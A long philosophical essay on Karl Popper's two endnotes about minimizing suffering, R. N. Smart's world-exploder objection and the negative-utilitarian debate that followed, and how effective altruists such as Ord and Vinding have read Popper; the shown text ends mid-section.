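# Karl Popper's notes on minimizing suffering and their place in suffering-focused ethics and s-risk thinking

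## What Popper wrote about suffering in The Open Society

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) proposed that governments should try to reduce avoidable suffering rather than increase happiness. The proposal appears in two endnotes, which together fill about a page of a long book about the roots of dictatorship. Later philosophers developed a theory from these notes, criticized it, and then returned to the notes to debate what Popper had meant.

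Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science from Vienna, wrote *The Open Society* while teaching in Christchurch, New Zealand. Kierstead (2019), in *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*, describes him as a Jewish intellectual in exile. By his own account, Popper decided to write the book on the day he heard of the invasion of Austria in March 1938, and he worked on it into 1943. He called it his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The book attacks totalitarian politics, which subordinates the individual entirely to the state, the race or the class. Popper traced the appeal of such politics back through Marx and Hegel to Plato. He defended instead an "open society", whose members may criticize their institutions and can remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

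In the two notes, Popper argued against classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. On that view, a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering. Suppose a policy gives ten people one more unit of happiness each and an eleventh person nine more units of suffering. The total rises by one unit, so a classical utilitarian should adopt the policy if no alternative does better. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick explicitly defended this equal weighting, as the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* notes. Popper saw a moral asymmetry between happiness and suffering, and held that relieving or preventing suffering matters more than creating an equal amount of happiness.

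The notes also depend on a contrast between two methods of reform. Utopian social engineering is Popper's name for remaking a whole society from a blueprint of the ideal state. Piecemeal social engineering attacks particular evils step by step, typically by changing one institution at a time, watching the results and correcting the mistakes. Popper preferred the piecemeal method because a reformer who changes everything at once cannot tell which change had which effect. He wrote that piecemeal engineering can be bold and need not stick to small problems, but that reformers should take on only as much complication as their experience has prepared them for.

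Popper's so-called "footnote" on suffering is a pair of endnotes among more than a hundred pages of notes at the back of volume 1: note 6 to chapter 5 (page 235 of the fourth edition, 1962) and note 2 to chapter 9 (pages 284–285). Popper cross-refers between them, so he evidently meant them to be read together. He does not use the term "negative utilitarianism" in either.

### The chapter 5 note

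In Chapter 5, which is about the difference between laws of nature and norms, Popper argues that nobody can derive a norm from a psychological or sociological fact. People have to adopt their norms, and they are responsible for the ones they adopt. In the note just before the one on suffering, he borrows the word "proposal" from the philosopher L. J. Russell for a suggested rule of conduct, partly because everybody knows that a proposal can be discussed. He uses similar language a few lines later, when he "suggests" a new formula.

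He introduces the chapter 5 note as a brief statement of what seem to him the most important principles of humanitarian and equalitarian ethics. There are three:

- **Tolerance.** People should tolerate everyone who is not intolerant and does not spread intolerance. This implies respect for the moral decisions of others, so long as those decisions do not conflict with tolerance itself.
- **"Minimize suffering."** Popper offers this as the short form of "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all", which is to replace the utilitarian "Aim at the greatest amount of happiness for the greatest number".
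- **The fight against tyranny.** Legislation, rather than the benevolence of persons in power, should safeguard the other two principles.

Popper bases his formula about suffering on the claim that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain". He adds that promoting happiness is "in any case much less urgent" than helping those who suffer and trying to prevent suffering. The two statements are not quite consistent, because if all moral urgency came from suffering, promoting happiness would have no urgency at all. But urgency is narrower than value. A doctor who treats the bleeding patient first does not imply that the other patients' health is worthless, and someone could accept everything Popper says about urgency while thinking that friendship or music matters a great deal.

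He also qualifies the formula. It covers only "avoidable" suffering, so it does not require governments to prevent suffering that no policy could prevent. Popper gives a separate rule for that suffering in the chapter 9 note. The formula is a principle "of public policy", so it mainly concerns legislators and voters. It is also one fundamental principle among others, "admittedly not the only one", and Popper does not say which should give way when they conflict. But his remarks on tyranny rule out applying the formula by handing power to a benevolent despot who is good at relieving pain.

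In this note, Popper objects to "Maximize happiness" on political grounds, saying in one bracketed sentence that the principle "seems to be apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship". He does not explain why there, so the reasoning has to come from his other passages. In the chapter 5 note, he says that preventing suffering has little to do with "matters of taste", while promoting happiness has much to do with them. A government that sets out to make people happy must therefore decide which tastes count. In a passage from volume 2 quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper writes that trying to make people happy leads people to impose their own "higher" values on others, in order to save their souls, as it were. A ruler who is certain of knowing what happiness is will find it hard not to impose that view on those who disagree.

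This is a good argument against having the state try to make people happy, but not for the moral asymmetry. A classical utilitarian could agree with every step, add that dictatorships make people miserable, and conclude that the state best serves total happiness by not pursuing it directly. To support the asymmetry, Popper needed a separate moral claim, which he simply asserts in the chapter 5 note and comes closer to defending in the other note.

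Note 18 to chapter 5 suggests that Popper did not intend much of a theory. In it he attacks "scientific" ethics, the ambition to write a code of norms so complete that anyone facing a hard moral decision could look up the answer in the index. He calls the idea absurd, and adds that achieving it would destroy personal responsibility, and therefore all ethics. It would be odd for someone who thought this to offer, in note 6, a single rule for ranking every possible act.

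### The chapter 9 note

Popper argues against Utopian engineering in Chapter 9, and the note on suffering is among notes on the same theme. The preceding note concerns the American writer Max Eastman, whom Popper suspects of Utopian leanings. The following note praises two articles on budgetary reform as a good example of piecemeal engineering.

Popper begins by denying that suffering and happiness, or pain and pleasure, are symmetrical "from the ethical point of view". He thinks the utilitarians got this wrong, as did Kant with the principle "Promote other people's happiness". His reason is that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", whereas a person "who is doing well anyway" has no comparable claim to be made happier.

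Most readers will recognize the difference Popper describes. A stranger with a broken leg has a claim on a passer-by that a cheerful stranger who would enjoy an ice cream does not. But the contrast depends partly on the phrase "doing well anyway". Because it compares a person in need with a person who is comfortable, it might show only that the worse off come first. Someone could believe that and still measure happiness and suffering on a single scale.

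Popper next argues that the formula "Maximize pleasure" assumes a continuous scale from pain to pleasure, on which degrees of pain are negative degrees of pleasure. Adding up a population's pleasures and pains and comparing the sums makes sense only on such a scale. Popper objects that, morally, pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and "especially" not when the pain is one person's and the pleasure is someone else's. In the example of the eleven people, a classical utilitarian would subtract nine from ten, but Popper rejects this step.

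The word "especially" marks the case of two people as the clearest one without limiting the claim to it, so on the face of it a person's own pleasures cannot outweigh their own pains either. This is much harder to believe, because people who accept blisters for the sake of a mountain walk do not seem to be making a moral mistake. Popper gives no argument for the single-person case, and he may not have given it much thought, since his subject is politics, where some people decide what others will bear.

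The two notes also differ in how much priority they give to relieving suffering. In the chapter 5 note, Popper calls happiness "much less urgent" than the relief of suffering, so a very large gain in happiness could still sometimes justify a very small pain. In the chapter 9 note, he writes that pain cannot be outweighed at all. He does not choose between the two positions. He does allow people to inflict harm to prevent worse harm, and in note 6 to chapter 9 he remarks that most of us do not doubt it is right to cut off a man's limb to save his life. But that choice only requires comparing one harm with another, not weighing pain against pleasure.

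Popper then repeats his formula, the least amount of avoidable suffering for all. He also demands that people share unavoidable suffering, "such as hunger in times of an unavoidable shortage of food", as equally as possible.

This sharing rule already departs from the idea of minimizing total suffering. Suppose a shortage will cause ten units of hunger in a village of ten people, whatever anyone does. The village can let one person bear all ten units, or each person can bear one. The total is the same, so minimizing it gives no reason to choose between them, but under Popper's rule the second is better. If dividing the food wastes a little of it, so that equal shares bring the hunger up to eleven units, minimizing the total means loading everything onto one person. Popper's sharing rule still counts in favour of equal shares, although one might object on his behalf that the eleventh unit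 was avoidable and so falls under the first demand, and the note does not settle the matter.

Popper introduces equal sharing with the words "and further", as something to demand in its own right. Someone who wants to minimize total suffering can reply that the two rules will mostly recommend the same thing. The tenth missed meal hurts more than the first, so sharing hunger usually lowers the total. That is probably true of food, but this argument makes equality a means of reducing the total.

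Popper ends the chapter 9 note by comparing ethics to science. In his *Logik der Forschung* of 1934, he had argued that scientists cannot establish a general theory as true but can show one to be false. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can prove. Scientists therefore do better to think of their task as eliminating false theories than as attaining established truths. Popper finds "some kind of analogy" with ethics, where it "adds to clarity" to state demands negatively, by calling for the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness.

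Popper rightly claims little for the analogy between ethics and science. It supports a way of stating aims, but it cannot show that suffering weighs more than happiness, just as the logic of refutation cannot show that errors are worse than truths are good. The analogy does help explain why the idea appealed to him. In both fields, he distrusted people who said they knew the final goal and trusted people who could point to a mistake.

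### How the wording changed

Popper revised the book in 1952, 1957 and 1962, and one change to the chapter 9 note bears on how firmly he held the asymmetry. In the 1962 text he says the point on which the utilitarians and Kant went wrong is "not completely decidable by rational argument". *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes an older version, which it dates to 1952, where he calls their two principles "fundamentally wrong" and says the point is "not one for rational argument". The older wording and its date are second-hand, but the difference is too specific to look like a copying error.

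The older phrase puts the asymmetry beyond argument, so that a person either sees it or does not, while the later one allows that arguments bear on the question but cannot settle it. The later phrase also fits better with *Utopia and Violence*, an address Popper gave in Brussels in June 1947. He held there that purely rational or scientific means cannot establish any decision about aims, but that argument may still be extremely helpful in reaching one. The revision therefore probably brought the note into line with a view he already held.

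Popper toned down other sentences too. In the introduction to the first edition, he wrote of the "identity" of Plato's theory of justice with the theory and practice of modern totalitarianism; by the fourth edition, he had changed this to "similarity". The sentence about negative demands also varies slightly. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) quotes Popper as saying that they add "to the clarity of ethics", where the 1962 text has "to clarity in the field of ethics". Smart may have been copying an earlier edition or misquoting, but the meaning is the same.

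Popper does not claim in either version to have proved the asymmetry. He writes "I believe" and "in my opinion", and refers the reader to one passage on the irrational aspect of ethical belief and to others on its rational aspect.

### Concrete evils and abstract goods

The Brussels address is the fullest statement of the political side of the idea. Popper published it in *The Hibbert Journal* in 1948 and reprinted it as a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). In most of it, Popper argues that Utopian politics ends in violence. Science cannot tell people which ideal society to choose, so disagreements between rival ideals are rather like disagreements between religions. A Utopian planner who fails to win over the rivals has to crush them. Reaching the ideal also takes a long time, and people's aims may change along the way, which would waste the sacrifices already made. The planner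 therefore has to keep suppressing criticism to hold the aim constant.

Popper's alternative is a rule of thumb that reformers should pursue the "elimination of concrete evils rather than the realization of abstract goods", and do so by direct means. For example, they should fight poverty by making sure everybody has a minimum income, and epidemics by building hospitals and schools of medicine. He tells his listeners to choose the most urgent evil of their own society and patiently try to convince others that they can get rid of it. He leaves happiness to private effort. He also repeats that nobody should balance one person's misery against somebody else's happiness, or make one generation suffer for the happiness of later ones.

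In the address, Popper also argues that people agree about evils much more easily than about ideals, a point missing from the two endnotes. Poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease exist now. Many people experience them every day, and the rest can hear about them from those who do. A listener can therefore check a complaint, compare it with others, and ask whether a proposed remedy would create something worse. Popper says we know ideal goods only from our own dreams and those of "our poets and prophets", and we can do little with such dreams except proclaim them.

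It is plausible that people agree more readily about evils, such as cholera, than about what an ideal society would look like. But people who agree that unemployment and national oppression are both evils may still disagree bitterly about which to tackle first and what to give up for it. Popper's own example of a direct remedy, a guaranteed minimum income, is the sort of measure that parties fight elections over. He could accept this objection without giving up much, because he wanted disputes that people could carry on by argument, and they can argue about the level of a minimum income.

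Popper also does not object to ambitious reforms. In the same address he recommends an international court and police force to suppress aggression between states and the ill-treatment of minorities, and he sees no reason why they should succeed less well than domestic courts and police. He accepts these enormous reforms because each addresses an evil that people can already identify, and none requires knowing what a perfect society would look like.

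## How R. N. Smart turned Popper's principle into negative utilitarianism

Popper offered his idea about suffering as advice on public policy, alongside two other principles. In 1958 R. N. Smart, a philosopher at the University of London who later became known, as Ninian Smart, for his work on religion, treated it as a moral theory and tried to refute it in a two-page article in the journal *Mind*. Smart quotes "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all" from the chapter 5 note and the remark about clarity from the chapter 9 note, calls the principle "negative utilitarianism", and immediately gives a counterexample.

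Ordinary utilitarianism is a complete standard of right action, since the results of the available acts are enough to determine which one is right. Smart understands negative utilitarianism as complete in the same way. The right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and happiness matters only so far as it affects suffering. Popper had claimed only that promoting happiness is less urgent than reducing suffering, not that it is worthless.

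The theory that Smart attacked is now called the strong version of negative utilitarianism. Weak versions also count happiness, but give suffering more weight. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) observes that most philosophers who use the term have the strong version in mind, as Smart apparently did.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that people now alive will otherwise go through, at least to some extent, before they die naturally. A negative utilitarian therefore has to call using the weapon the ruler's duty. But Smart says we should "assuredly regard such an action as wicked", so something must be wrong with the theory. He later calls the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder", hence the name world-exploder argument.

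The argument works even if life is mostly happy. A single future toothache is enough, because the strong version gives happiness no weight against suffering. Smart was not the first to think of it. In *The World Destruction Argument*, published in *Inquiry* in 2019, Knutsson (2017) credits the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised the objection in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot make up for some evils.

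The table uses invented numbers to show how the theories differ. Suppose a government can leave things as they are, run a relief programme that slightly reduces people's enjoyment, or kill everyone painlessly. The last two columns show weak negative utilitarianism, with each unit of suffering counted twice in the first and five times in the second.

| Option | Suffering | Happiness | Happiness minus suffering | Suffering counted twice | Suffering counted five times |
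|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | −200 |
| Relief programme | 60 | 290 | 230 | 170 | −10 |
| Painless destruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian chooses the relief programme, with a total of 230. A strong negative utilitarian considers only the suffering column and chooses destruction. This result is awkward for a theory that began with Popper, because the relief programme is the kind of policy he wanted governments to adopt.

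For a weak negative utilitarian, the answer depends on how much more suffering counts than happiness. If it counts twice as much, relief is still better, but destruction becomes better once the weight exceeds 290 divided by 60, or a little below five. The threshold would be lower in a world with more suffering and less happiness. Some philosophers use happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, and on that version destruction is better however much happiness there is.

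The weights raise their own difficulty, which Fricke (2002) explains in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*. To say that a certain pleasure and a certain pain are equal in size, we probably have to ask which pains people would accept for which pleasures. If we then give the pains double weight, we overrule the judgements that gave us the scale. We would have to tell someone who would gladly accept the pain for the pleasure that this is a bad trade, and it is hard to see what could justify that.

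Fricke tries to repair the principle by letting a person's happiness make up for that person's own suffering, but never for anyone else's. Only suffering that remains uncompensated over the rest of someone's life then needs to be minimized. This fits ordinary choices, such as running through the rain to see a film, and it removes the duty to kill people who are glad to be alive. But Fricke admits that it would still require killing happy people if nothing else could prevent uncompensated suffering. A ruler who could only use the weapon or leave it alone would therefore have to use it if a single person faced a life not worth living.

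### Killing one person at a time

Smart next applies the theory to the killing of individuals. Under negative utilitarianism, painless killing benefits the person killed. The obvious objection is that others would suffer, because relatives would grieve, a family might lose its breadwinner, and a society without a rule against murder would fall into chaos. Smart answers that mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, since the victim has escaped future pain, and that a state could handle the other problems by licensing "controlled murder". The method would not have to be painless either, because a lifetime of toothache and illness usually outweighs the brief pain of a dagger in the back.

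The point about mourning is weak, because irrational grief hurts as much as any other kind and a negative utilitarian has to count all of it. Clark Wolf, a philosopher who defends a relative of negative utilitarianism, similarly argues that people would find out about a policy of killing the miserable and become more wretched and frightened, according to Tabatabaei (2026) in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*. That seems right, and it probably defeats the licensing scheme.

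It does not answer the case of the weapon, which leaves nobody to grieve or be afraid. The British writer David Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian, objects that nobody could plan the extinction of all sentient life painlessly, and that even contemplating it causes distress. But the planners' distress would be small compared with all the suffering still to come. Knutsson's point about animals is a better practical objection. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room to live and suffer, and no humans would be left to help them. Smart can avoid this objection by supposing that the weapon kills the animals too. He was testing what the theory implies in an imagined case, so facts about real weapons do not answer his criticism.

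### The other two principles

Near the end of the article, Smart concedes that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, because Popper also had principles of tolerance and of resistance to tyranny, and the world-exploder is presumably intolerant, tyrannical or both. These two principles seem to rule out the bottom row of the table, since a ruler who kills everyone overrides the decisions of all those who want to live, and they have no law to protect them. Of the two remaining rows, "minimize suffering" favours relief.

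One of Smart's two answers is that tolerance and resistance to tyranny are not basic principles, because we can justify them by their effects. Even a tyranny that is benevolent for a generation leads to misery in the long run. After the explosion there is no long run, so the reason for resisting tyranny no longer applies.

Popper's wording gives this some support. In the chapter 5 note, he wants legislation to safeguard the other two principles, so the fight against tyranny is at least partly a means. But one of those principles is tolerance, which Smart never derives from the reduction of suffering. A useful side effect also doesn't show that a principle has no other basis. A doctor can defend asking for consent by arguing that frightened patients avoid hospitals, and still think it wrong to operate on an unwilling patient even if nobody would ever hear about it.

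Smart's other answer is that even if all three principles are basic, they conflict in this case, and "if we take NU seriously, surely we should over-ride the other principles." He offers little argument for this. Popper had asked people to take the principle seriously as one of three, and someone who does so may let tolerance override it. Smart can fairly say that Popper never ranked the three principles. The other two count against the explosion, but nothing in the note guarantees that they outweigh a large enough reduction in suffering.

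Readers of Smart's article tend to overlook his concession that the negative formula has some advantages as a "conservative political principle", since people agree more readily about evils than about goods. Popper had made the same point in his Brussels address, so the two men were not far apart on politics.

### Popper's reply

Popper answered Smart, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord places the answer in section 13 of "Facts, Standards, and Truth", a 1962 addendum to volume 2 of *The Open Society*. According to Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper supposed that Smart's unpleasant conclusion would follow if "Minimize suffering" were a criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as a criterion, only as one of three rules of thumb. This is Ord's paraphrase, not Popper's wording, and later writers have disagreed about it.

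If the paraphrase is accurate, Popper accepted the argument but denied that it applied to him. His denial is consistent with the addendum. *Facts, Standards and Truth*, an online guide to the addendum, reports that Popper argued there that people can look for the truth without a criterion of truth, and that ethics, like science, has no final authorities. He could hardly have offered a test that settles every moral question in the same essay. The denial is also consistent with his attack in *The Open Society* itself on the idea of a complete moral code.

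"Rule of thumb" is a surprisingly weak phrase, however, since in the chapter 5 note Popper had called the formula a fundamental principle of public policy. The reply also does not address the chapter 9 note, where Popper says that, morally, pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure. That is a claim about the relative weight of pain and pleasure, and it cannot easily be a rule of thumb. Anyone who accepts it has given up the most natural explanation of why the explosion would be wrong, the classical utilitarian one that it would destroy a great deal of happiness. Popper would need another reason, such as that the victims have not agreed to die. That is a respectable position, but he did not work it out in either note.

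### What other philosophers made of the argument

The first long discussion came in 1963, in a symposium between H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins, two philosophers sympathetic to Popper. Acton granted that sudden, painless destruction would be an effective way of eliminating suffering. But he argued that eliminating suffering is different from reducing it, or from reaching "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", and that only reduction was a plausible aim. Tabatabaei also gives the standard answer from R. N. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, that denying elimination is a kind of reduction is like denying zero is a number.

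J. J. C. Smart is plainly right about the arithmetic. Acton's distinction works better as a reading of Popper. Popper's formula, the least avoidable suffering "for all", seems to assume that there will be people to benefit, whereas a strict minimizer has no reason to care whether there are any.

Watkins argued that life might evolve again after the explosion, so the ruler would have to destroy the possibility of life, which is beyond human power. Tabatabaei notes the reply that millions of years without suffering would still be an improvement by negative utilitarian standards. This is a good reply unless there is reason to expect the new life to suffer more than the old.

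Sources disagree about whether Watkins was a negative utilitarian. Tabatabaei counts both Popper and Watkins among the theory's defenders, while J. J. C. Smart (1989), in a chapter written in Watkins's honour, says that both considered it and rejected it. Watkins's own words, which Knutsson quotes, explain the disagreement. He called himself "anti-evil rather than pro-good" and a "sort of negative utilitarian", but added that some things are bad without involving suffering. This view falls outside R. N. Smart's definition and is probably closer to Popper's.

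J. J. C. Smart endorsed the world-exploder argument in his own work but did not think it refuted Popper. In the 1989 chapter he writes that the principle of charity, the rule that we should interpret a writer as holding a sensible view where the text allows it, should stop us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother R. N. Smart's sense. Popper had at least two other principles, so J. J. C. Smart thinks anyone who insists on the label must also call Popper "singularly muddle headed". Fricke also says that Popper was not a utilitarian, and treats the formula as the starting point for a family of theories that others had to construct.

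A charitable reading settles what Popper held, but it does not show that his principles are compatible. Jeremy Shearmur, the author of a book on Popper's political thought, raises this problem without relying on the example of destroying the world. Popper wanted the state to relieve avoidable suffering and also to protect each citizen's liberty, which he called "protectionism". Shearmur objects that these aims can conflict and that Popper never says how to weigh them. Suppose that during an epidemic a government could relieve much suffering by forcing nurses to work in fever hospitals. Popper forbids sacrificing the nurses for other people's pleasure, but he says much less about sacrificing them to relieve other people's pain.

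Shearmur thinks that liberty should have priority, given how much Popper took from Kant, but doubts that this solves the problem. Popper wrote about reducing suffering as an agenda for governments. He did not explain how this applies to conscientious people who do their jobs, help their neighbours and give something to charity, or how much more they owe. This seems a more serious criticism of Popper than R. N. Smart's, because it concerns the view he actually held and because governments face such choices all the time.

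### Rights and replacement

One way to deal with both criticisms is to add rights. Wolf suggests combining negative utilitarianism with the rule that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. Tabatabaei also proposes a right to life, because he worries that people who think only about reducing suffering may slide towards eliminating those who suffer. His evidence includes the mass deaths at Jonestown and in the Heaven's Gate movement, which are doubtful examples because neither group was trying to minimize the world's suffering. But the proposal does not depend on them, and a right that takes priority over reducing suffering would forbid the explosion outright. With such rights added, the theory is no longer a complete utilitarian standard but one principle about suffering among others. This is roughly what Popper had before Smart renamed it, except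 that the rights now have a set priority.

Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism differently, by arguing that a similar objection applies to classical utilitarianism. In a fourth option for the table, someone kills everybody painlessly and replaces them with new beings who have 110 units of suffering and 400 of happiness. The total is 290, better than the relief programme's 230, so a classical utilitarian ought to kill and replace everyone. A negative utilitarian would rank this option last, because it contains the most suffering.

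J. J. C. Smart said that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only by believing, like Schopenhauer, that most lives are more miserable than happy. Knutsson rightly replies that this pessimism is unnecessary, since even people with good lives can prevent a higher total of well-being. He also argues that killing to prevent worse things, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, whereas the prospect of creating happier beings does not seem enough to justify killing anyone.

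This weakens R. N. Smart's claim that positive utilitarianism "does better in these matters", but it helps negative utilitarianism only when compared with theories of the same type. Someone who thinks no total of happiness or suffering could justify killing everybody will count both examples as objections to utilitarianism, and can still agree with Popper that suffering is the more urgent concern.

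## How negative utilitarians and effective altruists have read Popper

Suffering-focused ethics is now the name for a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not they are utilitarian. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most of these views are pluralistic, meaning that they treat other things as morally important too. Many of their defenders belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Popper's reputation has some importance there, partly because critics of negative utilitarianism like to say that no respectable philosopher has ever held that view.

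### The abolition of suffering

*Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a page on a website linked to the negative utilitarian David Pearce, credits Popper with coining the theory's name in the chapter 5 note, but R. N. Smart coined it. NPTEL's *Module 6*, part of an Indian online course, cites the page and repeats the mistake. Fricke is more careful, writing only that Popper suggested the formula and that the view "has been called" negative utilitarianism. The difference matters because a student who thinks Popper named negative utilitarianism will naturally assume that he meant to found a theory.

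Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. The page concedes that this would require a global bioengineering project rather than piecemeal social engineering, so negative utilitarians need the kind of Utopian planning Popper abhorred. It says Popper would not have appreciated the irony that their theory is no less "totalitarian" in its policy implications than communism or fascism, though far more compassionate.

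A plan to redesign the nervous systems of every animal on Earth looks like Utopian engineering, because it starts from a picture of the final state, would take generations, and would leave nobody able to tell which change had caused which effect. But Popper's view does not rule out biotechnology itself. Suppose doctors develop a gene therapy for one painful disease, watch the results, correct their mistakes and move on to the next. Each step is piecemeal and makes more suffering avoidable, so a formula calling for "the least amount of avoidable suffering" would seem to recommend it. A century of such steps might leave very little pain.

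Popper would have objected to committing everybody to the end state in advance and overriding those who refused, because this violates his principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny. The page mentions neither principle, and Pearce's own theory has no obvious place for them. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, Pearce told its researcher Magnus Vinding in 2024 that morality is exclusively about reducing suffering. The irony therefore comes less from the technology than from treating one of Popper's principles as the only one.

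### Toby Ord's Popper

Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* in 2013, after learning to his surprise that some of his friends in effective altruism accepted the theory. Most of the essay argues against it, but a short historical passage makes four claims about Popper:

- The idea of negative utilitarianism mainly traces back to Popper's remarks in *The Open Society*.
- Popper made those remarks while trying to construct three practical principles for public policy.
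- He meant "Minimize suffering" as just one of three rules of thumb, and not as a guide to individual action.
- He was therefore not a negative utilitarian, or a utilitarian of any other kind.

In the chapter 9 note, Popper contradicts the utilitarians on a point of principle. If he had offered only a rule of thumb, as some readings suggest, he could have agreed with Ord, who is sympathetic to classical utilitarianism. Ord thinks a classical utilitarian can reasonably concentrate on suffering in practice, because relieving misery typically does more good than using the same resources to make happy people happier.

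Ord's arguments against the asymmetry therefore apply to Popper, and one of them starts from the example Popper gives. In that example, the person who needs relief is also the worse off of the two, so Ord asks readers to choose between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers to help the wretched person, or even hesitates, was responding to Popper's example at least partly out of concern for the worst off.

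This is a good test, and most people would probably help the wretched person. But the asymmetry may still play a part in their thinking, because people can care both about who is worse off and about what kind of help is needed.

Ord's main argument concerns trades within a person's own life. Suppose everyone wants to accept five units of suffering in return for ten units of happiness, measured by their contribution to well-being. Everyone would gain, yet the trade is wrong under any theory that counts suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness. If happiness can never outweigh suffering, every such trade is wrong, however much happiness it brings.

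Popper faces the same problem. His principle of tolerance might stop a government from forbidding the trade, but he would still have to call it a bad one. A reply to Ord on the website Socrethics gives the same answer as Fricke, ruling out compensation only between different people, and cites page 284 of *The Open Society* in support. But this changes Popper's "especially" to "only", which gives a different and more plausible view.

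### Magnus Vinding's reply

In *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding (2022) agrees with Ord that Popper was not a utilitarian but disputes nearly everything else Ord says about him.

Vinding first objects to the idea that Popper was writing only about public policy. He fairly complains that Ord quotes the chapter 9 note but describes its context from the chapter 5 note, and that Ord discloses only in an endnote that there are two passages. But Vinding is mistaken when he says that Popper does not invoke the three principles in or around the quoted text, and that a reading limited to practice or policy "has no basis in Popper's text". The chapter 9 note refers the reader to the part of the chapter 5 note that states the suffering principle, and the chapter and the neighbouring notes are political too.

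The chapter 5 note contains some support for both Ord and Vinding. Popper says that his formula could become a fundamental principle "of public policy", which favours Ord. But he also introduces all three principles as principles of "humanitarian and equalitarian ethics", and denies the symmetry of suffering and happiness "from the moral point of view", which favours Vinding. These statements are compatible if the asymmetry is a general moral claim and the formula applies it to politics.

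Popper's objection to Kant, which Ord leaves out of his quotation, supports this interpretation. Kant thought each person has a duty to promote other people's happiness, so Popper's disagreement with him can hardly be about government alone.

Vinding's best evidence comes from chapter 24, in the second volume. Popper writes there that "the fight against suffering must be considered a duty", whereas the right to care for other people's happiness is a privilege confined to "the close circle of their friends". The remark about happiness must concern private persons, since only they have friends, and it would be odd if the contrasting duty applied only to governments. Ord's claim that the principle had nothing to do with individual action is therefore doubtful as an account of the book, whatever Popper later told Smart.

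In the same passage, Popper calls pain, suffering, injustice and their prevention the "agenda" of public policy. Vinding concludes that Popper ranked reducing suffering even higher than an ordinary moral duty, because he also made it a foremost aim of politics, and that Ord's reading is "in some sense an inversion" of Popper's view. Vinding seems right about the phrase "rule of thumb", which is too weak for something Popper called a duty.

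Vinding overstates when he says that suffering has "unrivaled moral priority" for Popper and outranks the other two principles, tolerance and the fight against tyranny. He argues that the fight against tyranny only safeguards the other principles, but this doesn't apply to tolerance. The chapter 24 passage also lists injustice beside suffering, as if it were a separate evil. Vinding's other evidence is Popper's remark about moral urgency, which is a narrower concept than value.

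His claim that Popper held the asymmetry for a long time is better supported. Even so, his evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the strongest quotations from *Conjectures and Refutations* come from the Brussels address of 1947, only two years after *The Open Society* appeared. The 1962 edition of *The Open Society* is better evidence, because Popper had revised the note by then but kept the denial of symmetry.

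Vinding also finds the structure of Ord's essay odd. Ord says he will argue against the asymmetry in negative utilitarianism and leave the utilitarian part alone. Popper accepted the asymmetry and rejected the utilitarian part, so showing that he was not a negative utilitarian does not put him on Ord's side, and he disagrees with Ord on the question the essay is about.

### Older roots of the asymmetry

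Whether Ord is right that the idea "mainly" traces back to Popper depends partly on which idea he means. Vinding finds an asymmetry between suffering and happiness in Buddhist ethics, Epicurus, philosophical pessimism and the English writer Edmund Gurney (1847–1888). He lists a chapter that Gurney published in 1887 among the defences of the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain threshold.

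The Buddhist philosopher Shantideva argued in the eighth century that we should "dispel the pains of all", as Knutsson and Vinding note in a 2024 introduction to suffering-focused ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views* (2016) includes the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński, who in 1914 accused utilitarians of ignoring the difference between promoting happiness and preventing suffering. Popper made nearly the same complaint three decades later.

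Epicurus's view resembles Popper's less closely. In a letter that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he says that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us, and that by pleasure he means freedom from bodily pain and mental agitation. On this view, a person who is free from both lacks nothing. Popper allows that such a person could become happier, but denies that there is a moral call to make them so. Epicurus was also giving advice on how to live well, whereas Popper was writing about what people owe to others.

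These examples show that Popper did not invent the asymmetry, though not that he took it from any of these writers. Ord was talking about negative utilitarianism, a narrower subject, and the academic debate under that name does begin with Popper, through Smart's article. Philosophers have since come to associate negative utilitarianism with him. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's bibliography, the philosopher Joseph Mendola wrote in 1990 that the theory was familiar "from the work of Popper and the Smart brothers", although both Smarts had rejected it.

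### Popper in general works on suffering

General works on suffering-focused ethics rely on Popper less than this dispute might suggest. Lukas Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* does not mention him, though two of its thought experiments improve on arguments he left unfinished.

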